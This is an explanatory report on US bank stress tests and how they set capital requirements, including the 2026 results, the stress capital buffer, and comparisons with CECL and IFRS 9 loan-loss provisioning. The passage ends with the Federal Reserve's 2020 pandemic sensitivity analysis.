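### How severe the scenarios were before 2008

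Central banks and the International Monetary Fund had run stress tests of whole banking systems for years before the financial crisis, and the results had mostly been reassuring. Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro Stress Tests and Crises*, examined whether such tests could have given a warning. For a large sample of past banking crises, they built a stress scenario from each country's own history, using a simple model of its output. In most cases, output fell further in the crisis than in the scenario.

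They also found that output had not been weak before many of the crises. In those cases the recession followed the banking crisis, so a test that starts with a recession and works out the damage to banks reverses the order of events. This is a smaller problem if the only aim is to check that banks have enough capital, but a serious one for anybody hoping to see a crisis coming.

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) concluded in *Stress-Testing Macro Stress Testing* that the tests before 2008 had failed to reveal the weaknesses behind the crisis. They argued that such tests are poor early-warning devices. Near the end of a boom, defaults are rare, asset prices are high and banks look strong. Loss models fitted to those years predict small losses, and people find it hard to take a severe scenario seriously. A good result may then make everyone more complacent. They thought tests could work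 much better once a crisis had begun, for deciding which banks need capital.

The Federal Reserve's guides deal with part of this criticism. The 10% floor and the rule for house prices produce a severe scenario in a boom even if nobody at the Federal Reserve expects trouble. But they cannot correct a loss model that underestimates banks' losses in that scenario. The guides also rely on history, mainly the crisis of 2007–2009, although the Federal Reserve can go beyond past extremes and add new risks when it sees them.

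Supporters of the tests reply that a scenario does not have to predict the next crisis. The Federal Reserve accepts that no single scenario can cover everything, but argues that if the scenario is severe enough, banks will also be able to survive other events that cause losses of a similar size. Capital can cover a loss whatever its cause, so a bank that can absorb $6bn of losses from a property crash can absorb $6bn from a war or a cyberattack.

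This is a good answer for a bank that would lose heavily in the scenario, as most lenders would in a deep recession. The first bank in the example would have enough capital for any event within the chosen distance, because the test measured its largest plausible loss. The answer fails for the second bank, because the test would set no capital requirement for it even though it could lose $21.6m. It also fails for a real bank whose main danger is something the recession scenario leaves out or moves the other way, such as a sharp rise in interest rates.

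## From projected losses to a capital requirement

Once the Federal Reserve has chosen a scenario, it estimates how the scenario would affect each bank's capital and decides how much capital to require. Since 2020 it has used a formula to turn the estimate into a requirement. Before that, it used the results to decide whether a bank could pay dividends and buy back its own shares.

### Nine quarters of losses and income

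In 2009 the banks made the initial loss estimates and supervisors challenged them. The Federal Reserve now runs its own models on data from the banks. According to its *Overview of Modeling Framework*, these models project each bank's income, losses and capital over nine quarters, assuming that its balance sheet stays about the same. For most types of loan, the models apply the expected-loss formula in each quarter with the probability of default they predict for a severe recession, so the result is the average loss in such a recession.

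Credit cards caused the largest losses in the 2026 test. The Federal Reserve's *Descriptions of Supervisory Models* explains how it estimates each of the formula's three factors for them:

- Probability of default. An account is in default once a payment is 120 days late, the borrower is bankrupt or the bank has written off the debt. The probability depends on the borrower's credit score, the credit limit, whether payments are up to date, and unemployment in the borrower's state.
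- Share lost. This is a fixed percentage, based on how much of their defaulted card debt banks have recovered in the past.
- Amount owed. Borrowers often use more of their credit limit before they default, so the model adds part of the limit to the current balance.

Suppose a customer owes $4,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, and the model assumes she would draw another 20% of the limit before defaulting. She would then owe $6,000. If her probability of default is 1.5% a quarter and the bank would lose 90% of the debt, the projected loss for the first quarter is 1.5% × 90% × $6,000, or $81. Over nine quarters, her chance of defaulting is 12.7%, and the projected loss is about $690, or 17% of her current balance. These inputs are illustrative, but the Federal Reserve's projection for all cards in 2026 was similar, at 17.1% of balances.

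The Federal Reserve fits the card model to data from the whole industry and applies the same equations to every bank. A bank with unusually reliable customers therefore benefits only if that reliability is reflected in the model's variables, such as credit scores. In 2026, projected loss rates on cards ranged from 9.5% at American Express to 22.7% at Goldman Sachs.

Loan losses reduce a bank's income through provisions. In each quarter of the test, the provision equals that quarter's losses plus whatever the bank must add to its allowance to cover losses over the following four quarters. Much of the cost therefore reduces income before the borrowers default.

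Losses from the global market shock and from the default of a bank's largest counterparty all fall in the first quarter. The Federal Reserve also projects losses from the default of companies and governments whose bonds are in the trading book, but spreads those losses over all nine quarters.

Income from ordinary business offsets some of the losses. The Federal Reserve projects this income in 23 parts, most with equations that combine the scenario with the bank's own record. Interest income from loans, for example, depends on short-term and long-term interest rates, the share of lending on credit cards, and what the bank has earned recently. For a few items, the model uses the median of the past eight quarters. A bank that has earned well lately will therefore tend to earn well in the hypothetical recession too. The Federal Reserve also deducts losses from fraud, lawsuits, computer failures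 and similar events, which came to $211bn in 2026.

After allowing for tax, the Federal Reserve calculates each bank's capital ratio in every quarter. The lowest ratio determines the result.

### When the Federal Reserve could block dividends

From 2011 to 2019, the test was part of an annual review called the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR). Each bank submitted a plan for its dividends and share buybacks, both of which reduce its capital. The Federal Reserve checked whether the bank could carry out the whole plan during the scenario and still have enough capital. In 2014, the main pass mark was Tier 1 common capital equal to 5% of risk-weighted assets.

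The example bank's capital ratio falls from 11% to 8% in its scenario before any payments to shareholders. If the bank plans to pay $0.4bn a year in dividends and spend $0.8bn a year on buybacks, it will pay out $2.7bn over nine quarters. That lowers its ratio to 5.3%, and it passes. With buybacks of $1.2bn a year, the ratio would fall to 4.4% and the Federal Reserve would object.

The Federal Reserve could also object on qualitative grounds if it thought a bank planned its capital badly. Supervisors looked at how the bank identified its own risks, how it estimated losses, and how well its board and internal controls worked, because a standardised test cannot fully capture each bank's particular risks. If the Federal Reserve objected to a bank's plan, the bank needed permission to make any payouts, though it was usually allowed to continue them at the previous year's level.

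The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) records objections to five of 30 capital plans. Zions, a regional bank, failed because its capital ratio fell to 4.4% in the stress test, although supervisors found no critical fault in its planning.

Citigroup passed the quantitative test with 6.5% but failed the qualitative one. Supervisors doubted its ability to project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business. They also found that its internal test scenarios did not reflect the full range of its activities. They had warned the bank about some of these problems before. No single problem would have justified an objection, but supervisors thought the problems together made the whole plan unreliable.

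The other three objections, to HSBC, RBS Citizens and Santander, were also qualitative. RBS Citizens' ratio in the severely adverse scenario was 9.0%, the fifth-highest of the 30 banks, so the common test could not have identified it as a problem.

Failing on quantitative grounds was easier to avoid, because a bank could reduce its planned payments once after seeing the preliminary results. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs would each have fallen below a required minimum under their original plans, and both passed by asking to pay out less. Zions did not revise its plan. The following year the Federal Reserve (2015) objected to two plans, both on qualitative grounds.

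Banks complained that the qualitative review was subjective and that CCAR was separate from their ordinary capital requirements. In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced its objections to banks' capital plans with a capital buffer. It still examines how banks plan their capital, but as part of ordinary supervision. Barr thinks the change may have made the test less valuable, because the Federal Reserve could no longer give as much weight to an individual bank's circumstances.

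### The stress capital buffer

The stress capital buffer is the capital that a bank must have above the minimum, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (fall in CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)

The fall is the difference between the bank's actual ratio at the start and its lowest ratio in the scenario. The dividends are those the bank plans to pay in the fourth to seventh quarters, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve Finalizes Stress Capital Buffer*.

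At the example bank, the CET1 ratio falls by 3.0 points and the $0.4bn of dividends adds another 0.4, so the buffer is 3.4%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 7.9%, before the surcharge for the largest banks. The bank's ratio of 11% is 3.1 points above the requirement. If its ratio fell by only 1.6 points in the scenario, the sum with dividends would be 2.0%, so the 2.5% floor would apply and the requirement would be 7.0%.

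Before 2020, this part of the requirement was 2.5% for every bank. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb calculated that the 2019 test results would have produced buffers from 2.5% to more than 8%. If a bank's capital drops below its requirement, the rule in the Federal Register (2020) restricts what the bank can pay out until it rebuilds it, though the bank has not failed the test.

The formula is more lenient than CCAR in some ways. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Board Establishes Stress Capital Buffer for Large Banks* explains that CCAR deducted nine quarters of planned payments and assumed the balance sheet would grow. The formula counts one year of dividends and no buybacks, and assumes a constant balance sheet. To pass CCAR with its original plan, the example bank needed a starting ratio of 5% + 3.0% + 2.7%, or 10.7%. Its requirement is now 7.9%, although it can no longer freely make buybacks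 that would take it below this level. For the largest banks, the formula is stricter in one respect, because it includes the surcharge, which CCAR left out of the pass mark.

### The results of June 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) gives these totals for the 32 banks over nine quarters:

| | $bn |
|---|---|
| Income from ordinary business, after expenses | 719.0 |
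| Provisions for loan losses | −634.7 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37.1 |
| Credit losses on securities | −6.5 |
| Other losses | −39.5 |
| Income before tax | 1.2 |

The headline figure of $708bn adds up all these losses, but uses the $625bn of actual loan losses instead of the provisions. In its press release, the Federal Reserve (2026) described the whole $708bn as loan losses. Neither figure includes the $211bn of losses from fraud, lawsuits and similar events, because the Federal Reserve had already deducted them from income.

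Credit cards account for $203bn of the loan losses, business loans for $158bn and commercial property for $77bn. First mortgages on American homes account for only $22.5bn, even though house prices fall by 30%.

Over the whole period, the banks roughly break even, and their aggregate CET1 ratio ends at 12.7%, almost where it started. The 1.6-point fall to 11.2% comes in the fourth quarter and equals about $200bn of capital. The ratio falls before it recovers because banks record trading losses at once and set aside provisions for later defaults, while their income builds up more gradually.

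Every bank stayed above the 4.5% minimum. First Citizens came closest, falling from 11.2% to 6.7%. DB USA, part of Deutsche Bank, fell the most, from 22.6% to 14.4%, but it started with far more capital than it needed. The ratio at Charles Schwab, which is mainly a broker, stayed above its starting level throughout the scenario.

A bank's result depends on its projected income as well as its losses. The Federal Reserve projected that Synchrony, a credit card lender, would lose 20.7% of its loans, the highest rate of any bank. But it also projected $25.5bn of income, compared with $16.7bn of provisions. Synchrony's capital ratio never fell more than 0.1 points below its starting level, and ended the scenario almost six points above it. If card customers borrowed less in a recession, or if the bank had to pay more for its funding than the model assumes, the result could be much worse.

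The CET1 ratio fell by less than 2.5 points at 20 of the 32 banks. The floor would set those banks' buffers unless their dividends made up the difference. But the results have no immediate effect, because the Federal Reserve has frozen existing buffers until 2027.

### Whether a test that every bank passes is too easy

The buffer rule makes it likely that every bank will pass. If the example bank has exactly the 7.9% it needs, loses 3.0 points in the scenario and pays 0.4 points in dividends, it ends at the 4.5% minimum. A bank that meets its requirement should therefore pass the next test, unless the projected fall in its capital ratio grows by more than the capital it holds above the requirement. Passing is a check that the rule is working, but the size of the fall is more informative.

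The banks also have a lot of capital to spare. The Federal Reserve (2020) put the common equity ratio of large banks at 4.9% in early 2009 and 12.2% at the end of 2019, and it was 12.8% by the end of 2025. Even if the models were so lenient that every bank's ratio should have fallen twice as far in the 2026 test, only First Citizens would have dropped below 4.5%.

Safer lending also explains some of the low losses. In 2009 supervisors expected first mortgages to lose 7–8.5% over two years, with house prices falling by about 27%. In 2026 the projected loss was 1.5%. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) reports projected losses in the 2024 scenario of 11.0% on mortgages above 80% of the house's value to borrowers with credit scores below 680, compared with 1.5% on mortgages at or below 80% to borrowers with scores of at least 740. About 64% of the mortgages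 in the data were in the safer group and 3% in the riskier one. The low projection still depends on the model's estimate of how often such borrowers default, and OFHEO's model got its default estimates wrong.

It is harder to conclude that banks have become stronger in the past few years. The aggregate capital ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test and by 1.8 in 2025, according to American Banker's *Banks cruise through Fed stress tests, earning capital break*. S&P Global (2026) reported that the 2026 fall was the smallest in at least seven years. These figures are not fully comparable, because some smaller banks take part only every other year. The Federal Reserve also attributed part of the small fall in 2025 to unintended volatility in its models, according to RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025).

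In 2026 the Federal Reserve projected larger loan losses than the year before, because banks had about 10% more loans and the scenario was harsher on company debt and commercial property. Higher projected interest income more than offset the increase in losses. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test as higher rate assumptions* (2026) attributes the better result to the scenario, in which the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell only to 2.3%, compared with 1.0% in 2025. Projected income rose from 2.3% of assets to 3.0%.

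The banks have about $24tn of assets, so that increase of 0.7% of assets is nearly $170bn over nine quarters. If it came in evenly, about $75bn would have arrived by the fourth quarter, adding 0.6 points to the aggregate CET1 ratio before tax. Without it, the fall in the ratio would have been about 2.2 points, larger than in the 2025 test. The scenario was only one cause of the increase. The Federal Reserve also points to higher revenue in 2025, which came largely from growth in lending and which its models carried forward into the recession.

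The models changed little. The Federal Reserve announced three notable adjustments for 2026, including a lower assumed loss on some defaulted loans that banks carry at market value. Losses on these loans are part of the $39.5bn of other losses, so the change cannot explain much of the overall result.

The 2026 test is therefore good evidence that most large banks could survive a recession like the one in the scenario, even if the models are fairly lenient. The shrinking projected falls in capital are weak evidence that banks have become safer, because interest rates and recent profits strongly affected the size of those falls.

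### Effects on investors and lending

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, in the 2017 version of their study, examined whether stress test results gave investors new information. They measured the size of each bank's abnormal return regardless of direction, so that gains and losses would not cancel out. When the Federal Reserve published results, share prices moved more than usual and investors traded more. The effect was greater at riskier banks and those with more debt. The researchers found no sign that the disclosures discouraged analysts from producing their own research.

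The results may also have become easier to predict. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found that projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated across the banks that took part in both tests. Losses were also highly correlated between the scenarios of the 2014 test. The paper suggested using more varied scenarios to make the tests more informative.

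These findings are compatible. Investors could predict which banks would lose most and still learn something from the size of the losses, the projected income or the decisions on dividends. Some predictability is reasonable, since a bank's loans do not change much in a year. Predictability becomes a problem if banks use it to improve their test results without reducing their risk. Barr recalls that in the late 2010s some banks bought cheap short-term protection against a deep recession like the one in the test, which reduced their projected losses by billions of dollars. But in a real downturn the protection would have become too expensive to renew, so it offered little safety. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

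Higher capital requirements can also affect borrowers. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) compared lending by tested banks with lending by other banks and found that tested banks reduced the supply of credit, particularly to riskier borrowers. The evidence did not support the opposite hypothesis, that tested banks would lend more to risky borrowers because they expected a government rescue.

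*Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés et al., 2020) finds that the banks most affected by the tests moved small-business lending away from riskier areas and charged higher interest on small loans. In risky areas, they mostly cut lending where they had no branches and raised rates where they had them. Smaller banks took over some of the business, so total lending to small businesses did not fall.

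The tests are partly meant to reduce lending to risky borrowers, so the first study does not show that they did harm. The second suggests that the cost to the economy was limited, at least where other lenders could step in. Some of the risk also moved to banks that the Federal Reserve did not test. It is hard to attribute all of this to the tests, because the largest banks faced several other new rules in the same years.

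### Britain and the euro area

The Bank of England and the ECB also use stress tests to set capital, but they leave more to judgement. The Bank of England's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, uses each bank's result to help set a confidential buffer for that bank. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considers the combined results when it sets a separate buffer for all banks, which it can reduce in a downturn.

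In December 2025 the committee cut its system-wide benchmark for Tier 1 capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. *Building a banking regime for the future* (Bailey, 2026) explains that the benchmark is a judgement about the level of capital that would best support long-term growth, and does not come directly from a stress test. More capital makes crises less likely but lending more expensive.

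The ECB sorts banks into groups according to how far their CET1 ratios fall in the test. Each group has a range of capital add-ons, and supervisors choose a figure within that range for each bank. This figure is called guidance, and a bank whose capital falls below it can expect closer supervision but no automatic limits on its dividends.

British and euro-area supervisors can therefore adjust for a result that looks wrong. Under the American formula, if an error in the models changes a bank's projected fall in capital ratio by one percentage point, its buffer changes by the same amount, unless the floor applies. But investors can see how an American bank's buffer follows from the published fall and the planned dividends, even if they cannot reproduce the models used to project the fall.

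## Stress capital compared with expected-loss provisions under CECL and IFRS 9

A stress test starts from a bank's reported capital, from which the bank has already deducted the loan losses it expects. American banks make this deduction under CECL (current expected credit losses), and banks in most other countries make it under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard. Both require a bank to build up an allowance, a stock of provisions, before its borrowers default. The stress test then counts the losses from defaults in a hypothetical recession, some of which the allowance already covers.

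### Why the rules changed after 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks used the incurred-loss method. A bank could make a provision only if something that had already happened, such as a missed payment, made a loss probable. It could not make one just because its economists expected a recession the following year. According to GARP, an association of risk managers, allowances were low early in the crisis as a result and peaked around 2010, which constrained lending while the economy was struggling to recover.

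The American and international accounting boards worked together on a replacement but issued different rules. IFRS 9 took effect in 2018. Most large American banks adopted CECL in 2020, and many smaller ones in 2023.

When a bank makes a loan under CECL, it records the loss it expects over the loan's whole life. It forecasts the economy as far ahead as it reasonably can and uses past loss rates for later years.

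IFRS 9 sorts loans into three stages:

- Stage 1 is for loans that have not become significantly riskier since the bank made them. The allowance covers losses from defaults in the next 12 months.
- Stage 2 is for loans that have become significantly riskier but are not in default. The allowance covers expected losses over the rest of the loan's life. A payment more than 30 days late normally moves a loan here.
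- Stage 3 is for loans already in serious trouble, usually with payments at least 90 days late. The allowance again covers the rest of the loan's life.

FASB, which wrote CECL, and the IASB, which wrote IFRS 9, disagreed about how much loss a bank should report when it makes a loan. Lenders charge for expected defaults in the interest rate, so a fairly priced loan is initially worth the amount lent. CECL still requires the bank to report a loss immediately, years before it earns the interest that covers the defaults. IFRS 9 avoids most of this initial loss, but leaves the bank with a smaller allowance for loans that later go bad.

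### One portfolio under both rules and a stress test

Suppose a bank makes $1bn of five-year loans. Each year 1% of the remaining borrowers default, and the bank loses 40% of what they owe. For simplicity, nobody repays early or in instalments, and losses in later years are not discounted.

| | Period covered | Defaults | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS 9, stage 1 | 12 months | 1.0% | $4.0m |
| CECL | 5 years | 4.9% | $19.6m |
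| IFRS 9, stage 2, with default risk of 3% a year | 5 years | 14.1% | $56.5m |
| Stress scenario | 9 quarters | 8.0% | $32.0m |

The five-year default rate is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, and a 40% loss on the defaulted loans comes to $19.6m. If nothing changes, the bank loses that amount under either rule. Under CECL it charges all of it to profit on the first day, while under IFRS 9 it charges $4.0m on the first day and slightly less at the end of each of the next four years. A Federal Reserve staff note (2021) makes the same point about the move from the incurred-loss method to CECL, which changes when a bank provides for losses but not how much it eventually loses.

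The third row shows what happens if default risk rises to 3% a year soon after the bank has made the loans. Under IFRS 9, the loans move to stage 2 and the allowance rises from $4.0m to $56.5m. Only $8m of the increase comes from the higher risk over the next 12 months, and the rest comes from the change of stage. Under CECL, the allowance also rises to $56.5m, but from $19.6m, so the charge is $36.9m, compared with $52.5m under IFRS 9.

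IFRS 9 measures the change in risk since the bank made the loan, so two equally risky loans can have very different allowances. Loans to borrowers who had a 3% default risk from the beginning would be in stage 1 and need an allowance of only $12m. In a recession, IFRS 9 therefore produces a large jump in allowances on existing loans that change stage, while CECL makes new lending to risky borrowers expensive because the bank must charge the full $56.5m on the day it lends.

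IFRS 9 also requires a bank to average over several possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. (CECL permits this but does not require it.) Suppose the bank gives a 60% probability to a default rate of 1%, 20% to a better economy with a rate of 0.6%, and 20% to a recession with a rate of 3%. The stage 1 allowance is then

0.6 × $4.0m + 0.2 × $2.4m + 0.2 × $12.0m = $5.3m

The recession alone would need $12m, but it adds only $2.4m to the weighted average. A stress test in effect gives the bad scenario a weight of 100%. The EBA mixed up the two methods in its 2011 test when it averaged a possible Greek default into a 14.5% provision.

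### Why the larger figure is not the stricter one

The stage 2 allowance of $56.5m is larger than the $32m loss in the stress scenario because it covers five years, while the scenario covers only nine quarters. This does not make IFRS 9 stricter than the stress test. The scenario's default rate of 8% over nine quarters is about 3.6% a year, and if it continued for five years, the loss would be about $68m.

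The figures also have different uses. An allowance is supposed to give investors an accurate picture of profit and loan value. It should equal the average loss, with no margin for safety. A large allowance can mean that a bank is cautious or that its loans are bad.

The stress loss never appears in the accounts. Supervisors use it to decide how much capital a bank needs, after counting the income and the allowance that would absorb part of it. Suppose the bank has $1bn of loans, which earn $10m a year after costs, and $110m of capital before making any allowance. The table shows the result for a small and a large starting allowance, ignoring tax and any allowance needed for the loans that remain at the end.

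| $m | Allowance of 4.0 | Allowance of 19.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 106.0 | 90.4 |
| Income over nine quarters | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Losses beyond the allowance | −28.0 | −12.4 |
| Capital at the end | 100.5 | 100.5 |

The bank ends with $100.5m of capital in both cases. With the small allowance, its capital falls by $5.5m during the scenario, and with the large one it rises by $10.1m. American supervisors base a bank's capital buffer on the fall in capital during the scenario, so a bank that has set aside a larger allowance in advance can have a smaller buffer without being any safer. It also has less capital to meet the requirement.

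### How the Federal Reserve treats allowances in its test

The Federal Reserve gives banks credit for their allowances, but it does not use CECL to project new ones. The Federal Reserve's *Aggregation Models* (2025) describes the formula it uses for loans. In each quarter of the scenario,

provision = losses in the quarter + change in the projected allowance + 1/9 × (projected allowance at the start − allowance the bank reported)

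At the start, the projected allowance is usually much larger than the bank's own, because it covers the next four quarters of the scenario, while the bank's is based on the actual economy. The last term spreads this gap evenly over the nine quarters.

Adding up all nine quarters cancels most of the terms:

total provisions = losses + projected allowance at the end − allowance the bank reported

A bank therefore doesn't get full credit for its allowance until the ninth quarter. If two banks have identical loans but one has a $9m larger allowance, that bank starts with $9m less capital. By the fourth quarter, the extra allowance has reduced its provisions by only $4m, so it still has $5m less capital than the other bank. In the 2026 test, the banks' aggregate capital ratio reached its low point in the fourth quarter. If a bank's own low point comes that early, the test counts part of the loss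 twice, once in the starting capital and again in the scenario.

Most banks still gain from the spreading, because it delays the cost of moving from their own allowance to the Federal Reserve's larger one. The Federal Reserve notes that a longer spreading period generally raises a bank's lowest capital ratio.

The four-quarter allowance comes from guidance that supervisors issued in 2006 for the incurred-loss method. Every bank in the test has since adopted CECL, and the Federal Reserve accepts that using it would best reflect their accounts. But CECL would require a scenario that covers the whole life of every loan, and the current scenario ends after 13 quarters. The Federal Reserve would also have to decide how soon banks realise that a severe recession has begun.

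The example portfolio shows how much that decision matters. Suppose the bank starts with its CECL allowance of $19.6m, the $32m of stress losses arrives evenly over nine quarters, and defaults then return to 1% a year. The table compares the bank's provisions under the Federal Reserve's formula with those under CECL if the bank foresees the whole scenario in the first quarter.

| Cumulative provisions, $m | Federal Reserve's formula | CECL with perfect foresight |
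|---|---|---|
| After one quarter | 3.0 | 22.4 |
| After four quarters | 11.8 | 22.4 |
| After nine quarters | 16.1 | 22.4 |

Real banks lack perfect foresight, so they would probably build provisions more slowly than in the last column. But they would have to provide for bad years as soon as they forecast them. A bank's capital could therefore fall sooner and further in a real recession than in the test, even if the test's default projections were correct.

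The Federal Reserve kept its older method through the 2025 test to reduce uncertainty and help banks plan their capital while it studied CECL. None of the changes it listed for 2026 affected the allowance. The models it proposed in October 2025 also used the four-quarter method. The Federal Reserve asked for comments on CECL but did not propose adopting it at that stage.

### Other kinds of double counting

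The test combines separate models, so it can count the same loss more than once. When a mortgage borrower stops paying, for example, the bank loses interest as well as part of the debt. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) would remove unpaid interest from the mortgage loss models, because the revenue model may already include it. This change was not on the list for the 2026 test.

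In a February letter, SIFMA (2026) and five other trade groups asked the Federal Reserve to look for overlaps elsewhere. One of their examples concerns bonds that a bank holds for trading. Suppose the global market shock cuts a bond's value from $100 to $80, and its issuer then defaults and repays $40. The bank has lost $60. If the default model started from $100 instead of $80, it would add a $60 loss to the $20 already counted, for a total of $80 instead of $60. The trade groups represent firms that would benefit from lower projected losses, so they have more reason to look for losses counted twice than for losses that every model leaves out.

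The Basel capital formula creates a different overlap because it assumes that provisions cover one year of expected losses, which would be $4.0m at the example bank. A CECL allowance of $19.6m exceeds that by $15.6m, and the whole allowance has reduced the bank's CET1 capital. The bank can count some of the excess as Tier 2 capital, a weaker category, but none of it counts towards the CET1 ratio.

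### IFRS 9 in the European test

The EBA's stress test has incorporated IFRS 9 since 2018. Banks project how many loans will move between stages in each of the three years, and how much they will have to provide as a result. They use the adverse scenario alone and treat its path as known in advance, whereas in their accounts they would average over several scenarios. A loan that reaches stage 3 stays there until the end of the test.

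A bank can therefore lose capital in the European test on loans that never default. If 30% of the example portfolio moved to stage 2 with a default risk of 3%, those loans would need an allowance of $17.0m, and the 70% left in stage 1 would need $2.8m. The total allowance would rise from $4.0m to $19.8m before any borrower defaulted. Under the Federal Reserve's formula, banks also provide for losses in advance, but for no more than four quarters.

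The European method is closer to what banks would report in a recession, but it depends more on the banks' judgement, because each bank decides what counts as a significant increase in risk. A bank that moves loans to stage 2 late will show smaller provisions in both its accounts and the test, unless supervisors challenge it.

### Relief for capital during the change

Supervisors did not want the new accounting rules to cut banks' capital ratios overnight, so they let banks phase in the effect. When the pandemic began in 2020, American supervisors extended this relief. A bank adopting CECL that year could, for two years, add back to its capital the whole increase in its allowance on the day of adoption, plus 25% of any later increase. The relief then shrank over three years and ended after 2024. The EU also extended its similar arrangement for IFRS 9 in 2020.

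Suppose the example bank's allowance was $4.0m under the incurred-loss method, rose to $19.6m when it adopted CECL, and reached $56.5m once default risk rose to 3%. Ignoring tax, the bank could add back to its regulatory capital the full $15.6m increase from adopting CECL and 25% of the later $36.9m increase, or $9.2m. Its regulatory capital would fall by $27.7m instead of $52.5m.

The example is harsh because all the loans are long-term and deteriorate together. Gullette and Stein report in the American Bankers Association's journal that Federal Reserve staff concluded the relief had offset CECL's effect on capital for American banks as a whole. They argue that supervisors should make such relief permanent so that higher provisions in a downturn do not force banks to cut lending.

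However, relief makes a bank's capital ratio look better than its accounts do. A bank that expects to lose $56.5m on its loans is weaker than one that expects to lose $4.0m, and a capital ratio that ignores much of the difference will mislead investors if the losses arrive. Supervisors could achieve the same result without hiding expected losses by lowering the capital requirement in a downturn instead of changing how they measure capital.

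### Provisions in 2020 and their release

The pandemic was the first recession under the new rules. In the first half of 2020, American banks made provisions of about $115bn, roughly four times as much as a year earlier, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They were responding to forecasts of mass unemployment and defaults. Governments then gave households and companies very large amounts of support, and most of the expected defaults did not happen. In 2021 the banks reduced their allowances and added a net $31bn back to their profits.

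The provisions of early 2020 turned out to be too large. But a forecast that takes account of a risk will often prove too pessimistic, and banks could not have known in March how much support governments would provide. The later release of these provisions also shows how expected-loss accounting can make profits more volatile. Banks reported very low profits when the outlook was worst and unusually high profits when it improved, although actual loan losses changed much less.

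The total includes banks that still used the incurred-loss method, so it does not show how much of the increase was due to CECL. The Federal Reserve staff note compared the allowances of banks that had adopted CECL with those of banks that had not. GARP quotes the note's conclusion that CECL generally makes provisions respond more to changes in the economic outlook. The effect varied widely by loan type, and other differences between the two groups of banks may also explain some of the gap in allowances.

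### Whether expected-loss rules amplify downturns

Higher provisions can worsen a recession if they reduce banks' capital and banks respond by lending less. The incurred-loss method had the same problem, but later in the recession. Expected-loss rules should help if banks foresee a recession while profits are still good, because they can then build allowances gradually. If a recession arrives without warning, banks have to record several years of losses at once, just as borrowers need credit.

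Two American studies found little sign of harm. Federal Reserve staff found limited evidence that CECL's effect on allowances was associated with weaker lending during the pandemic. *CECL Standard and Banks Information Production* reports that the quality of banks' provisions improved after they adopted the rule, especially at banks that had invested more in the staff and systems needed to apply it. These banks' lending also became less sensitive to economic uncertainty. A bank that knows more about its borrowers may have less reason to cut lending to all of them when the outlook is unclear.

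But the American experience in 2020 is a weak test of the worry about capital, because the relief had removed much of the link between provisions and capital ratios. If lending held up, either CECL was harmless or the relief worked, and comparing adopters with other banks cannot easily show which. Gullette and Stein favour the second explanation, which also supports their case for permanent relief.

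The clearest evidence of amplification comes from China, where banks switched to expected-loss rules at different times. Chen and Huang (2026) used records of individual loans from the pandemic to compare banks that had switched with those that had not. The banks using expected-loss rules cut lending more sharply, charged higher interest margins and became more selective. The effects on the companies that borrowed from them persisted.

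Chen and Huang compared loans made to the same borrowers by banks that had switched to expected-loss provisions and banks that had not. If a company borrows from one of each and only the bank using expected losses cuts its lending, a fall in the company's demand for credit or in its prospects probably doesn't explain the cut, because both banks face the same company. This makes the study more convincing than a comparison of total lending, although the banks that switched early may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how they reacted to the pandemic. Chen and Huang also found that the new rules improved the screening of borrowers and the quality of loans. They suggest keeping the rules but adding safeguards for downturns.

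*The procyclicality of loan loss provisions*, a review of the research for the Basel Committee, called for more robust evidence before regulators decided whether to intervene. In later studies, expected-loss rules seem to make provisions react faster. The Chinese results suggest that this can reduce lending when a recession comes as a surprise, while the American results suggest that the damage is small when supervisors protect banks' capital ratios. None of these later studies covers an ordinary recession that banks could see coming, which is the case the rules were written for.

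## The pandemic of 2020 as an unplanned check on the tests

The 2020 recession was the first severe one since the Federal Reserve began testing large banks every year. It pushed unemployment well above the peak in that year's test scenario, but banks lost far less than the test projected. Governments and central banks gave borrowers so much support that these small losses are hard to interpret.

### The February scenario and the actual recession

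The Federal Reserve designed its scenario in late 2019 and published it in early February 2020 in *2020 Supervisory Scenarios for Annual Stress Tests Required under the Dodd-Frank Act*. The scenario described a severe recession of an ordinary kind, with stress in company debt and commercial property.

| | February scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10%, third quarter of 2021 | 14.7%, April 2020 |
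| Unemployment in September 2020 | Still rising | 7.9% |
| Share prices | −50% by the end of 2020 | −30% in February and March, then a recovery |
| Banks' aggregate CET1 ratio, from 12.0% | Low of 9.9% | 12.7% by the third quarter of 2020 |

In this scenario, the 33 banks in the test would have made $489bn of provisions over nine quarters. American banks of all sizes actually provided about $115bn in the first half of 2020 and later reversed part of that.

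### Three shapes of recession

By mid-March, the Federal Reserve could see that the economy might do worse than its scenario. Quarles (2020), in *The Adaptability of Stress Testing*, explains why it did not start again. Randal Quarles, then its vice chair for supervision, said that it lacked the time and data for a complete new test. Instead it ran the February scenario as planned and added what it called a sensitivity analysis, with three paths that it drew up in early April from the range of private forecasts:

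- V-shaped: a very deep recession, but the economy regains much of the lost output and employment by the end of 2020.
- U-shaped: unemployment stays near its peak for several quarters and recovers slowly.
- W-shaped: the economy rebounds, then a second outbreak late in 2020 causes another recession.

The results come from the Federal Reserve's *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020). In the last column, a quarter of the banks had a ratio at or below the figure shown.

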